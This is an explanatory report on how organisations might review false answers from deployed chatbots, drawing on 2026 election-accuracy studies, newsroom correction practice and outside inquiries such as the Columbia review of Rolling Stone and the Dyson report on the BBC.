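# Designing incident reviews for factual failures by deployed AI systems

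## What a factual failure is and how a false answer comes about

An incident review is an inquiry into something that has gone wrong. When an AI system has given a false answer, the reviewers try to establish what the system said, why it said it, whom it harmed and what should change. Hospitals, airlines and newspapers have long investigated their own mistakes. Companies that run chatbots have much less experience of this, and they have not agreed on who should investigate or what the report should contain. These questions are pressing because so many people use chatbots. Roughly a quarter of American adults use them every day, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. Some of those people ask about things where a wrong answer will harm them, such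 as a voting deadline.

### False, and presented as true

A factual failure is a false statement that a deployed AI system presents as true. The definition covers any cause because, when someone first notices a false answer, nobody knows whether a stale web page, a badly written instruction or the model itself produced it, and the reviewers have to find out.

An answer that was once true but is now false counts as a factual failure. When ISD researchers asked six chatbots about mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, all six wrongly stated, in English or in Spanish, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could by itself invalidate the ballot. A court had ended that rule in 2025. Omissions are harder to classify. An answer that fails to mention provisional ballots may harm a voter just as much, but if every sentence in it is true, there is no false statement to correct. The ISD researchers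 sensibly counted such answers separately.

The phrase "presents as true" matters as well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine Le Point. Le Point had published no such report; pro-Russian websites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Six paragraphs down, Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation. That caveat is better than nothing, but Meta AI had still presented the false statement about Le Point as true.

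Deliberate misuse differs from factual failure. Someone who asks a chatbot for a fake news article and then posts it got what they asked for, and they are responsible for the deception. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a deepfake used in a scam, where the tool that generated it may have worked as designed. Its example of failure is a legal drafting tool that invents a precedent, which then ends up in a court filing. The guide treats misuse and failure as aids to analysis that can overlap. A loaded question, however, is not misuse. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. A person who had seen only the Kremlin's version could ask that in good faith, and a system that answered by explaining Ukraine's motives would have failed.

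The definition also excludes contested opinions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR story, reports that NPR tested five chatbots with invented New York voters before the midterm elections of November 2026, and four eventually produced lists of candidates to consider. Producing such a list may break a company's own rules, but there is no record to check a preference against. A rough test is whether a reviewer could write a correction, which is possible for a wrong election date but not for a list of candidates.

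Some answers are borderline cases of factual failure. In early 2024, testers objected when Anthropic's Claude called allegations of fraud in Georgia's 2020 election "a complex political issue", according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Several official reviews had upheld the result. The phrase is more vague than false, but it could easily lead a reader to believe that the outcome was still in doubt.

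### How an answer is assembled

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece based on all the text so far, and the software then picks one. Any of the inputs to this process can cause a false answer.

The first ingredient is the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training so that the model predicts text well. They stay fixed until the developer releases a new version, so they can't reflect changes to election law made after the date of the training text. The second is the system prompt, standing instructions that the company places before the user's question and that the user usually doesn't see. The company might use it to keep answers short or to send voters to an official site.

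Many products then add retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a question is asked and give them to the model as source material. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT's voting answers draw on data from Democracy Works, which compiles registration rules and deadlines with state and local officials. Retrieval can correct outdated information in the model's weights, but it can also bring in an outdated or dishonest page, and sometimes it doesn't happen. In the ISD study, only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and de la Fuente and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model had not run a search.

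The model's input also includes the conversation so far and any profile the product has saved about the user, so two people who type the same words may give the model quite different inputs.

The last cause is chance. For 2026, Arizona gave voters five calendar days after Election Day to fix a signature that officials could not match, where an earlier rule had given five business days. Suppose an answer about this rule has reached the words "voters have five", and the model gives a probability of 70% to "calendar" and 30% to "business" as the next word (these percentages are invented). The software draws at random in those proportions, so about three runs in ten go wrong. The rest of the answer builds on that word, so a wrong draw may lead to a wrong deadline even if the model counts the days correctly.

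A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 the odds stay at 70 to 30. At *T* = 0.5 they become roughly 84 to 16, and as *T* approaches zero the likelier word wins almost every time. A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If the model had favoured "business", a low temperature would have produced the wrong deadline on nearly every run.

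So the same question can get a true answer once and a false one later, even if nobody has changed the product. Small changes in wording also matter. Utah asks mail voters to write a four-digit identifier on the ballot, but officials can use the signature instead if the identifier is missing. When asked directly about this rule, the chatbots in the ISD study mentioned the signature option in 10 of 12 answers. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the identifier, and only four of those explained the signature option.

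The pattern of errors across products can be a clue to which ingredient was at fault. In Arizona, five of the six chatbots gave the old signature deadline in at least some answers, and accuracy on the state's questions varied fairly little between models. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of current, easily found pages, which affected all the models. In Ohio, accuracy ranged from 83% for the best model to 30% for the worst, which they put down to differences in the models' abilities. These inferences are reasonable, but they rest on one run of each question and concern groups of answers, so they cannot explain why a particular voter got a wrong answer.

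### Who is involved

In this report, the developer is the party that trains the model. The deployer is the party that offers it to the public in its own product or service, as Air Canada did with the website chatbot that misinformed a passenger about fares. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The user is the person who asks the question.

The fourth party is the person or organization the answer is about, who may never have used the system. In one conversation, Meta AI attributed a fabricated story to the magazine Le Point. Neither the magazine nor the soldiers accused in the story took part in that conversation. People in this position may learn of a false statement late or never, and they usually have no copy of it, so a complaints button inside the app does little for them.

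The vocabulary varies between sources. Atherton and McGregor use "deployer" more broadly, for anyone who intentionally uses a system in a real setting, including a law firm or an attacker. They record the harmed party separately, whether or not that party was a user.

### When a failure becomes an incident

Most false answers cause no harm, but the two best-known definitions of an AI incident both depend on harm. The definitions differ in how they treat harm that nearly happened.

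The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury to people's health;
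- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Misinformation and damage to an individual's reputation both fall under the third kind of harm. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a hazard, a category that includes near misses. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the same two definitions to news reports worldwide.

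The AI Incident Database, a public archive of documented cases, uses a broader definition. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. An allegation is enough because the database does not adjudicate claims. The AI system need not be the sole cause; the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event is a near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, so cases where a built-in safeguard prevented it usually don't count.

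The Arizona deadline shows where the definitions differ. In 2026 the fifth calendar day after the election was Sunday 8 November, and the fifth business day was Tuesday 10 November. A voter who trusts the wrong answer, turns up on the Monday and loses their vote has suffered an incident by either definition. If a county clerk calls on the Friday and gives the voter the right date, the database can still record an incident, but the OECD would class it as a hazard. If nobody acts on the answer, the database's editors would usually call it an issue or a product error. On a literal reading, the OECD could still count it as a hazard, since somebody could plausibly have relied on it.

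Neither definition is generally accepted. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found the same split in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), with most policy-oriented definitions tied to harm that has occurred. Reporting laws set their own thresholds. The wider definition looks better for learning, since the clerk's phone call doesn't change why the answer was wrong. But false statements are common, and a team that had to investigate every answer that might have hurt somebody would never finish.

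How to count incidents is also unsettled. If one model gives ten thousand people the same wrong deadline, that could count as one incident or ten thousand. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems. The OECD's phrase "series of events" at least allows many small harms to add up to a serious incident.

### How often it happens

Incident databases are a poor guide to how often chatbots get things wrong. The OECD's monitor is compiled from news articles, and the OECD acknowledges that it probably captures only a subset of incidents. To measure the error rate, researchers have to ask chatbots questions and check the answers. Several groups did so in 2026, mostly because of the American midterms.

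The most widely reported figure came from a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which NPR covered on the eve of the vote in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The nonprofit announced its results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). Researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI products. Of the answers about voting logistics that they sampled in October, 13.9% stated a fact that was wrong or out of date. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

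Anthropic objected that the researchers had collected some answers through its API, the interface that programmers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that its own comparison had found API and web answers comparable. Similar disputes will recur in incident reviews because a model without its usual system prompt is in effect a different product.

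The ISD study is smaller and easier to inspect. In June 2026 the researchers collected 2,400 answers by asking six chatbots twenty questions per state, for ten states, in English and Spanish. Fifteen of the twenty were ordinary voter questions. The headline figure was that 29% of the English answers to those fifteen fell short, but more than half of these were incomplete rather than outdated or inaccurate. Only outdated or inaccurate answers match the definition of a factual failure, and they made up 12% of the answers in English and 18% in Spanish.

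The other five questions per state contained a false or misleading claim. The chatbots did much better on these, refuting the claim in 91% of English answers and affirming it in about 1%. De la Fuente and colleagues warn against reading their results as national averages, because they deliberately picked states with recent legal changes or a history of controversy.

A test of chatbots on foreign propaganda was similarly encouraging. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions in July 2026, and on average they debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots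 also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which failed if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse than the plain links. Google disputed the method, arguing that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

Chatbots have no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the questions asked and on what is counted. Falling short on a quarter of answers was a good result when professional propagandists had built the questions as traps, but 13.9% was a poor result for voters when the questions were ones people actually type into a search box. The unit of counting matters because a long answer offers many chances for an error. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports a Forum AI study in which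 nearly 36% of answers to election questions contained at least one factual error. On questions where the answer matters, the 2026 voting studies put outright errors at roughly one answer in eight, far too many for anyone to investigate one by one.

### Three models of review

AI companies can borrow three practices from professions that have been handling errors for much longer. Newsrooms publish corrections, which are public notices of what was wrong and what is right. In an outside review, investigators who did not work on the product examine the failure against public standards. Engineers write a postmortem, an account of the failure, its causes and the resulting tasks, usually on the understanding that nobody will be punished for what it reveals.

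## The newsroom model: correct the record in public

Newspaper corrections rest on the idea that whoever publishes a falsehood has misled the audience and is responsible for correcting it, even if a critic or rival points out the mistake. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*, a guide for reporters and editors, describes a pact in which audiences trust a newsroom to give them accurate reports. Leaving known errors uncorrected erodes that trust.

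Editors expect a correction to carry a label and a date, and to stay up. Without a label, an editor could replace a wrong number online in seconds and most readers would never know it was there. The New York Times requires a labelled correction even if someone notices the mistake seconds after publication, explaining that "there is no five-second rule" (Concord Monitor, 2025). The date lets people who read the story earlier work out whether they saw the wrong version. The notice has to stay up because copies and links keep circulating after the newsroom has fixed its page.

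When an AI company fixes a false answer by updating the model or the system prompt, it makes the same silent change. Later users get a better answer, but people who already received the false one aren't told unless the company separately notifies them.

### From complaint to correction

Suppose a newspaper has printed Arizona's old deadline for fixing a ballot signature. A county clerk notices and calls the newsroom.

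Reports of errors have to reach someone whose job is to handle them, so the Ethics and Journalism Initiative wants newsrooms to publish a phone number or email address for errors. *Telling the Story*, the Associated Press' rulebook, requires journalists to alert a supervising editor to serious errors as soon as possible, including errors in a colleague's work.

Next, somebody checks the claim against the law. If the story was right, the newsroom tells the caller so and leaves the text alone. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative says journalists should never "correct" an accurate statement, whatever the pressure. A company that edited its chatbot's answers whenever a powerful person complained would look responsive but make the answers worse.

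When a story is wrong, an editor decides what to publish. In 2013 the Washington Post told reporters not to take fixes straight to the web producers. Either the section's assigning editor or an editor on the central desk had to approve a substantive correction, according to a memo reported on by Poynter (2013), a journalism training institute. This makes sense because the reporter who made the mistake has the most reason to play it down.

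Then comes the wording. The Associated Press insists on the word "correction" and bans softer labels such as "clarifies" or "minor edits" for a factual error. Newsrooms disagree on whether to repeat the mistake. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal usually do, so that readers can judge how serious it was. Reuters avoids it unless the correction would make no sense otherwise. Carol Robidoux, who publishes a local news site in New Hampshire, told the Concord Monitor that she learned never to repeat an error. In the Times's manner, the Arizona notice might read:

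> Correction, November 2, 2026: An earlier version of this article misstated the deadline for fixing a ballot signature. It is five calendar days after Election Day, not five business days. The last day is Sunday, November 8.

A correction should be about as prominent as the mistake. One editor quoted by the Concord Monitor once ran a large front-page correction because the original story had been just as visible. The newsroom also has to correct the error everywhere it appeared, including social media posts and phone alerts. If the Associated Press makes an error in a live broadcast, it tries to correct it in the same newscast.

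Finally, the newsroom records the correction where people can find it. Newsweek's *Policies and Standards* points readers to a public list of errors. The New York Times has printed its corrections in a fixed place since 1972, according to the Online News Association, a professional body for digital journalists. Some newsrooms also hold what the Ethics and Journalism Initiative calls a "mistake autopsy" to find out how the error happened, but this is for the staff, and the public notice seldom explains the cause.

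### Corrections, clarifications, editor's notes and retractions

A correction replaces a false statement with a true one, while a clarification addresses a statement that was accurate but likely to mislead. If a newspaper had been as vague as Claude was about the fraud allegations in Georgia, its editors might well have published a clarification.

An editor's note covers problems that correcting a single fact would not fix, such as unfair framing or a breach of the newsroom's own standards. The Columbia Journalism Review found that the New York Times was much slower to publish these notes than corrections, sometimes taking months. The paper took two days to concede in a note that an opinion article by Senator Tom Cotton should not have run, and seven months to add a note to an essay in its 1619 Project, about slavery in American history. Disputes over framing take longer to resolve than a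 wrong date, which an editor can check in minutes, because they have to go through people who may disagree.

A newsroom retracts a whole story when its central claim can no longer be supported. Newsweek retracts articles openly instead of making them disappear. In 2011, Reuters published a column that wrongly said the media company News Corp. had received billions in tax refunds. Reuters announced that it had withdrawn the column, then deleted it, so links to it led to an error page. After criticism, Reuters decided to put a notice on top of any such story in future, Poynter (2011) reported. Rolling Stone magazine went further and asked outsiders to investigate a story it retracted.

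Newsweek distinguishes errors from stories that were right when published but are now out of date. It leaves those stories up and may add a dated update. The same distinction would help with chatbots. If a chatbot told a Pennsylvania voter in 2024 that a missing date could invalidate a mail ballot, that voter may need an update. A voter told the same thing in 2026, after a court had ended the rule, should get a correction because the answer was already wrong.

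### How often newspapers correct their errors

The best-known study of whether newspapers follow the rules for correcting errors is about two decades old. Scott Maier, a journalism researcher at the University of Oregon, collected 3,600 local stories from ten American newspapers. According to Slate, the researchers wrote to one person with first-hand knowledge of each story and asked whether it had the facts right. About 69% replied, and they reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of those they had checked. The newspapers had corrected 23 of the 1,220 stories, just under 2%.

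Newspapers cannot correct errors that nobody reports to them, and only about one person in ten had complained. Maier explained in Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine, that many of the rest thought the error too small to bother with, while others expected no result or even feared that the paper would retaliate. The 130 complaints that people did make led to only four corrections, or 3%.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Maier took the sources' word for what was wrong, and most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong job title or age. The figures also come from printed newspapers and predate most current rules for online stories. Even so, four corrections from 130 complaints is a poor record, especially since most editors and reporters in surveys Maier cites believed that detected errors were always corrected. Around the time he wrote, the Washington Post's ombudsman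 found hundreds of unanswered correction requests, a few of them several years old.

More recently, Trusting News, a group that advises newsrooms, reported that fewer than half of American adults say journalists admit their mistakes at least some of the time. Readers can't see a mistake that nobody corrected, so their opinion doesn't show whether newsrooms have improved since Maier's study.

The number of corrections a newsroom publishes is a poor measure of its accuracy. The New York Times averaged one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, after it had started inviting complaints by email and a free phone line. When the broadcaster NPR began looking for its own errors in earnest, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. An AI company with a long public list of false answers may likewise be more careful than a competitor with no list, though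 customers and journalists may well conclude the opposite.

### What a retraction does to belief and trust

Editors often argue that admitting mistakes makes readers trust them more. Freitag, Gochee and colleagues tested this in *The Corrections Dilemma* with 2,862 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone first saw an imitation Twitter feed in which CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. CBC had actually run this story and later retracted it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to five groups and showed them a second feed. One group saw CBC retract the story, another saw an outsider question it, two saw both messages in different orders, and the fifth saw neither.

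Among people who saw neither message, 63.3% still thought the claim somewhat or very accurate. The outsider's doubts brought that down to 53.2%, and CBC's own retraction to 19.0%. The researchers also measured both belief and trust in CBC on four-point scales:

| Message in the second feed | Gain in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
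| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, outsider first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

So the editors were wrong about trust, at least in the short run, although the loss was small compared with the gain in accuracy. CBC could not have fully avoided that loss by staying silent, since the outsider's message also lowered trust in it somewhat. People who saw both messages had less accurate beliefs than people who saw only the retraction. Freitag and colleagues suggest that the second message diluted the first or confused readers.

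The comparison between CBC and the outsider is not quite fair, because CBC admitted in its tweet that its reporting "fell short of our standards", while the outsider only asked why anyone had trusted such a source. Some of the difference must come from how strongly each message was worded, and the experiment cannot separate that from who sent it. It also tested a single story, from a broadcaster few Americans feel strongly about. And everyone in the retraction group saw the retraction, which rarely happens in real life.

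The result still gives AI companies a reason to issue their own corrections rather than leave them to journalists. A plain admission from the company that runs the chatbot would probably persuade far more people than a reporter's doubts. But the company would also lose trust by admitting the error, and it decides whether to publish the correction. The American Press Institute, which trains news organizations, tries to counter the similar incentive to hide errors in newsrooms. It recommends praising staff who correct errors quickly and disciplining anyone caught hiding one.

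### When a newsroom's own AI gets it wrong

Newsrooms now use AI tools themselves, so they have had to decide whether their existing rules for corrections still apply. In 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that contained quotes fabricated by an AI tool. The usual procedure needed little adjustment, because Ars Technica had published the article under its own name, so responsibility was clear, and there was one text to withdraw.

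The political news company Politico took a different position on an AI tool it offered to subscribers. It argued that the tool was outside the newsroom, which would exempt its output from newsroom standards, including those on corrections. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of corrections, because subscribers do not know which department built a tool and decide whether to trust its answers based on Politico's name.

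The same reasoning applies to any company that puts a chatbot on its website. If an airline's chatbot invents a refund rule, the airline should tell the passenger about the error, even if another company trained the model, because the passenger relied on the airline.

### Who would see a chatbot's correction?

A newspaper gives all its readers the same story and keeps a copy, but a chatbot generates a new answer each time, usually for one person, and the public has no archive to consult. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old rules as current, and in a handful of cases a model's answers were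 clearly inconsistent from one occasion to another.

Because many users got the right deadline from the chatbot, a company in this position can truthfully say only that some users received a wrong one between certain dates. There is also no obvious place to put the notice. Few people who asked about a ballot signature in October would think to check the company's website for errors in November.

Unlike a newspaper, a company that has kept its users' conversations can look for the false statement in them and notify the people who received it, ideally in the same conversation. It would first search its logs for questions on the topic, then use an automated check to pick out the answers that contained the error.

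That check will make mistakes, and even a low error rate can misdirect many notices. Suppose a chatbot has given a million answers about Arizona ballots, 10,000 of them with the wrong deadline, and the check catches 95% of the wrong answers but also flags 1% of the right ones (all these numbers are invented). It will flag 9,500 wrong answers and 9,900 right ones, so over half the notices will go to people who were never misinformed. The notices can still work if their wording is true for everyone, such as "the last day to fix your signature is Sunday, November 8, and some of our earlier answers were wrong." "We gave you the wrong date" would be false for most recipients and might lead them to doubt a correct answer.

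Direct notices may also fail to reach people who used the chatbot without an account or who deleted their conversations. Searching conversations for the error also raises a privacy problem, especially if the topic is an illness and a family shares the account. I think a wrong voting deadline would justify the search, but a wrong film date would not.

When another company runs the chatbot, the developer may have no record of the conversation. News agencies have long faced a similar problem, because most people read their reports in other companies' newspapers. When the Associated Press corrects an error from an earlier day, it asks the subscribers that used the wrong information to carry the correction too. A developer could ask the same of its deployers. Reuters has found that the procedure has to suit the channel. Its fact-checking desk doesn't send reports over the wire, so it has a separate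 corrections policy, which Reuters describes in its submission under *Criteria 6.5* of the International Fact-Checking Network's code.

Private notices to users do not help the people and organizations that a false answer describes, such as the magazine Le Point. A company that follows the newsroom model therefore needs to publish a list of corrections as well as notify users.

### Chatbots as readers of corrections

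A public list may be useful even if few people read it, because chatbots with retrieval can find it. They may also pick up new facts quickly. Over two weeks in February, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting from six regional services. The best systems chose the right answer over 90% of the time, even though the events had been in the news for only hours. But the questions were multiple choice, and recognizing the right answer is easier than producing it unprompted.

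Corrections also seem to help a model when its input includes them. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which models judged claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had already assessed. The models did far better when the researchers gave them selected fact checks.

Full Fact (2026) tested the more realistic case, in which a fact check is online and the chatbot may or may not use it. Its staff asked several models about fake images and false claims before and after publishing fact checks on them, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some answers improved after publication, but two of Google's Gemini models were still wrong, and xAI's Grok corrected one error but introduced another. Google objected to the choice of models.

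The test cannot establish that the fact checks caused the improvements, because other outlets may have covered the same claims, the companies may have updated their products, and answers vary by chance. But the remaining errors show that publishing the truth does not reliably correct a chatbot's later answers, and removing a false claim from the model itself is even harder.

A correction can make matters worse if software misreads it. In an earlier case, Full Fact found that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was giving people false information and naming Full Fact as the source. Full Fact's articles open with two boxes, one containing the claim under examination and the other a short verdict. Alexa had apparently read out the claim as if it were the answer. Full Fact had to infer this from examples it collected, because Amazon gave it no explanation. The case is another reason for the Reuters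 practice of not repeating errors, although users need to recognize the false answer they received. A sensible compromise is to put the true statement first and never give the false one its own sentence.

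## The outside review model: independent investigators and published standards

When an organization investigates its own serious failure, the investigators usually work with the people they question. Some may have approved the work that went wrong, and all of them will suffer if the findings are damning. Supporters of outside review think such an inquiry cannot be credible, however honest the staff are. They want someone with no stake in the result to investigate and to judge the failure against standards written beforehand, so that nobody can choose the standards after seeing the evidence.

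An organization can commission a one-off review, members of the public can take a complaint to a standing body, or a permanent investigator can examine accidents across an industry.

### Columbia's review of Rolling Stone

Rolling Stone magazine asked the Columbia Journalism School in New York to investigate a story it had retracted. In November 2014 the magazine had published an account of a gang rape at a University of Virginia fraternity, told by a student it called Jackie. About two weeks later the reporter lost confidence in the account, and the magazine withdrew it as the Washington Post prepared to publish its doubts. The police later found no substantive basis for the account.

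Sheila Coronel, Steve Coll and Derek Kravitz of Columbia describe the generous terms of their review in the Columbia Journalism Review's *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*. Rolling Stone gave them the reporter's records and the drafts of the article. They could write about anything they judged relevant and in the public interest, and the magazine agreed to publish the whole report online, unedited, after a legal review. Neither the school nor the reviewers took a fee, though the magazine paid their expenses.

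The reviewers accepted one restriction, leaving the story's fact-checker unnamed because she was a junior employee who could not make the final decisions. Several people also refused to answer questions that they said would invade attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's conversations with lawyers confidential. As a result, the reviewers never learned what concerns, if any, the magazine's lawyer had raised before publication.

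Their report, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Rolling Stone's investigation*, shows how one omission passed through every level of the magazine. Jackie had said that three friends met her on the night of the attack, and she attributed unflattering quotations to them. The reporter relied on Jackie to put her in touch with the friends and never found them. Her editor let this go, gave the friends false names and printed a quotation from one of them without telling readers that it came from Jackie. The fact-checker wrote on a draft that this friend had not been interviewed and asked whether anyone could confirm the quotation with him, but the editors left the passage as it was. She did not raise this with the head of her department, who read the final draft and did not object. The managing editor, Will Dana, had assumed that fact-checking would resolve any gaps. If anyone had called the friend,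 he would have told them that the conversation Jackie described never happened.

The reviewers could reconstruct this only because they had the drafts. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the fact-checker's note might be a failed test or a message from an employee who spotted the fault before launch. An investigator who sees only the chatbot's answers would never know about the warning. The editor remembered asking repeatedly whether the reporter could reach the friends, while the reporter remembered nobody pushing her to do it, and even with full access to the documents, the reviewers could not tell who was right.

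The records did not support the Rolling Stone editors' explanation that they had been too deferential to a woman who seemed to have survived a terrible crime. Jackie had never asked the reporter to avoid the three friends or withhold details from the fraternity. Yet the reporter told the fraternity's local president only that there were allegations of gang rape and asked for a comment. After publication, the fraternity checked its bank records and social media archives and said it had held no party that night.

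Dana told NPR that none of the findings surprised him because he had already done his own postmortem, according to MPR News' *Report on retracted 'Rolling Stone' rape story cites 'systematic failing'*. In the same interview, though, he attributed the bad decisions to deference. He had apparently worked out what happened but kept the kinder explanation of why, so the magazine may still have needed outside investigators.

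The reviewers recommended that Rolling Stone ban pseudonyms or use them much more rarely, check damaging claims with the people they concern, and give those people enough detail to respond. The senior editors unanimously believed that their systems did not need to change. Dana still issued more explicit guidelines, and in his introduction to the report (Coronel, Coll and Kravitz, *Rolling Stone and UVA*, 2015) he apologized and formally retracted the article. When the report came out in April 2015, the magazine had not suspended or punished anyone. Coll explained in the Columbia Journalism Review's *What was the single point of failure at Rolling Stone* (2015) that the reviewers had not called for dismissals because they had found no lying or invention. He also thought outsiders had too incomplete a record to decide fairly whether someone should lose their job.

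The review had one weakness as an example of the outside review model. The reviewers had no written code to apply, so they measured the magazine against what they called basic, even routine practice. Coll argued that whether such rules were written down mattered less than whether everyone in the newsroom expected them. That is probably true for preventing errors, but a written rule would have helped in judging them afterwards, because the editors would have found it harder to reply that their policies had been fine all along.

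### Lord Dyson's review of the BBC

In 1995 the BBC journalist Martin Bashir had a graphic designer fake bank statements, which he showed to Earl Spencer, the brother of Diana, Princess of Wales. Bashir then obtained a television interview with Diana. BBC managers looked into the faked statements in 1996 and concluded that Bashir was honest but had been unwise. In 2020, after the BBC released old papers under freedom of information law and Earl Spencer protested, the BBC commissioned Lord Dyson, a retired senior judge, to investigate both the interview and its own earlier inquiries.

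Dyson (2021) concluded in *Report of The Dyson Investigation* that Bashir had used the fake bank statements to deceive Earl Spencer into introducing him to Diana, a serious breach of the BBC's 1993 guidelines on straight dealing. Dyson called the managers' investigation "woefully ineffective". They had never asked Earl Spencer for his version and had believed Bashir even though they knew he had lied three times about whether he had shown the statements to anyone.

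Insiders and an outsider had examined the same events and reached opposite conclusions, which is about as direct a test of this model as anyone is likely to find. The comparison is imperfect because Dyson had a team of solicitors, many more documents and the benefit of hindsight. But the managers could have telephoned Earl Spencer without any of those advantages. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it investigates a false answer using only its own logs and nobody contacts the person who relied on that answer.

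The terms of the two reviews differed in several ways:

| | Columbia on Rolling Stone | Dyson on the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anything the reviewers judged relevant | Set questions, which the BBC agreed |
| Evidence | Reporter's records, drafts, interviews | BBC and private documents, written statements, 18 interviews |
| Standard | Ordinary reporting practice | The BBC's written guidelines of 1993 |
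| Protection for individuals | Junior fact-checker unnamed | 14 days to answer any planned criticism |
| Paid help | None; expenses only | Solicitors appointed by the BBC |
| Time taken | Several months | Six months |

Dyson's terms of reference limited what he examined. He wrote them himself and the BBC approved them, according to BBC News' *Princess Diana interview*. They covered the interview and the investigations of the 1990s, so he did not examine why the BBC had rehired Bashir in 2016, which he considered too loosely related, the Jersey Evening Post reported. When the BBC accepted his findings in full, the House of Commons' Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (2021) replied that it still had serious questions. Littleton Chambers' *Independent investigations*, written by barristers, puts "terms of reference matter" first among its points for anyone commissioning an inquiry.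 If an AI company asks a reviewer only why its chatbot gave a wrong voting deadline, the reviewer may never examine why the company ignored the first twenty complaints about it.

Neither review could force anyone to cooperate. Dyson, who had no power to compel testimony or documents, called the cooperation he received remarkable. Both organizations were under intense public pressure by then. A company under less pressure could decline to commission a review or withhold embarrassing documents.

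### Standing complaints bodies

A standing complaints body can investigate without an invitation from the organization at fault. In Britain, most newspapers belong to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which covers more than 1,800 titles from about 100 publishers, according to IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*. Membership is voluntary and the publishers pay for it. Some prominent newspapers, including the Guardian and the Financial Times, handle complaints themselves.

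IPSO applies the Editors' Code, whose first clause requires publishers to take care not to publish inaccurate information and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. These duties are separate, so a newspaper that fails to check a story can breach the first even if it corrects the error quickly.

A recent case shows how much this test can establish without the publisher's help. In May 2025 the Telegraph's website ran an article about a banker's family who earned £345,000 a year but could no longer afford five holidays because of rising school fees. Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist with no connection to the story, complained that the family did not seem to exist. The photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014. The Telegraph had removed the article after seven hours, and it later apologized and denied speculation that AI had written it. It had interviewed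 nine people for an internal investigation, but when IPSO asked how the article came to be published, the newspaper cited confidentiality and refused to add to its earlier account.

In IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026), the complaints committee found a serious failure of care despite the Telegraph's refusal, because a publisher is expected to show what care it took and the newspaper had produced no evidence of adequate checks. The committee also decided that no correction could repair an article in which the newspaper could verify almost nothing, so it ordered the Telegraph to publish the ruling and link to it from the top half of the homepage for 24 hours.

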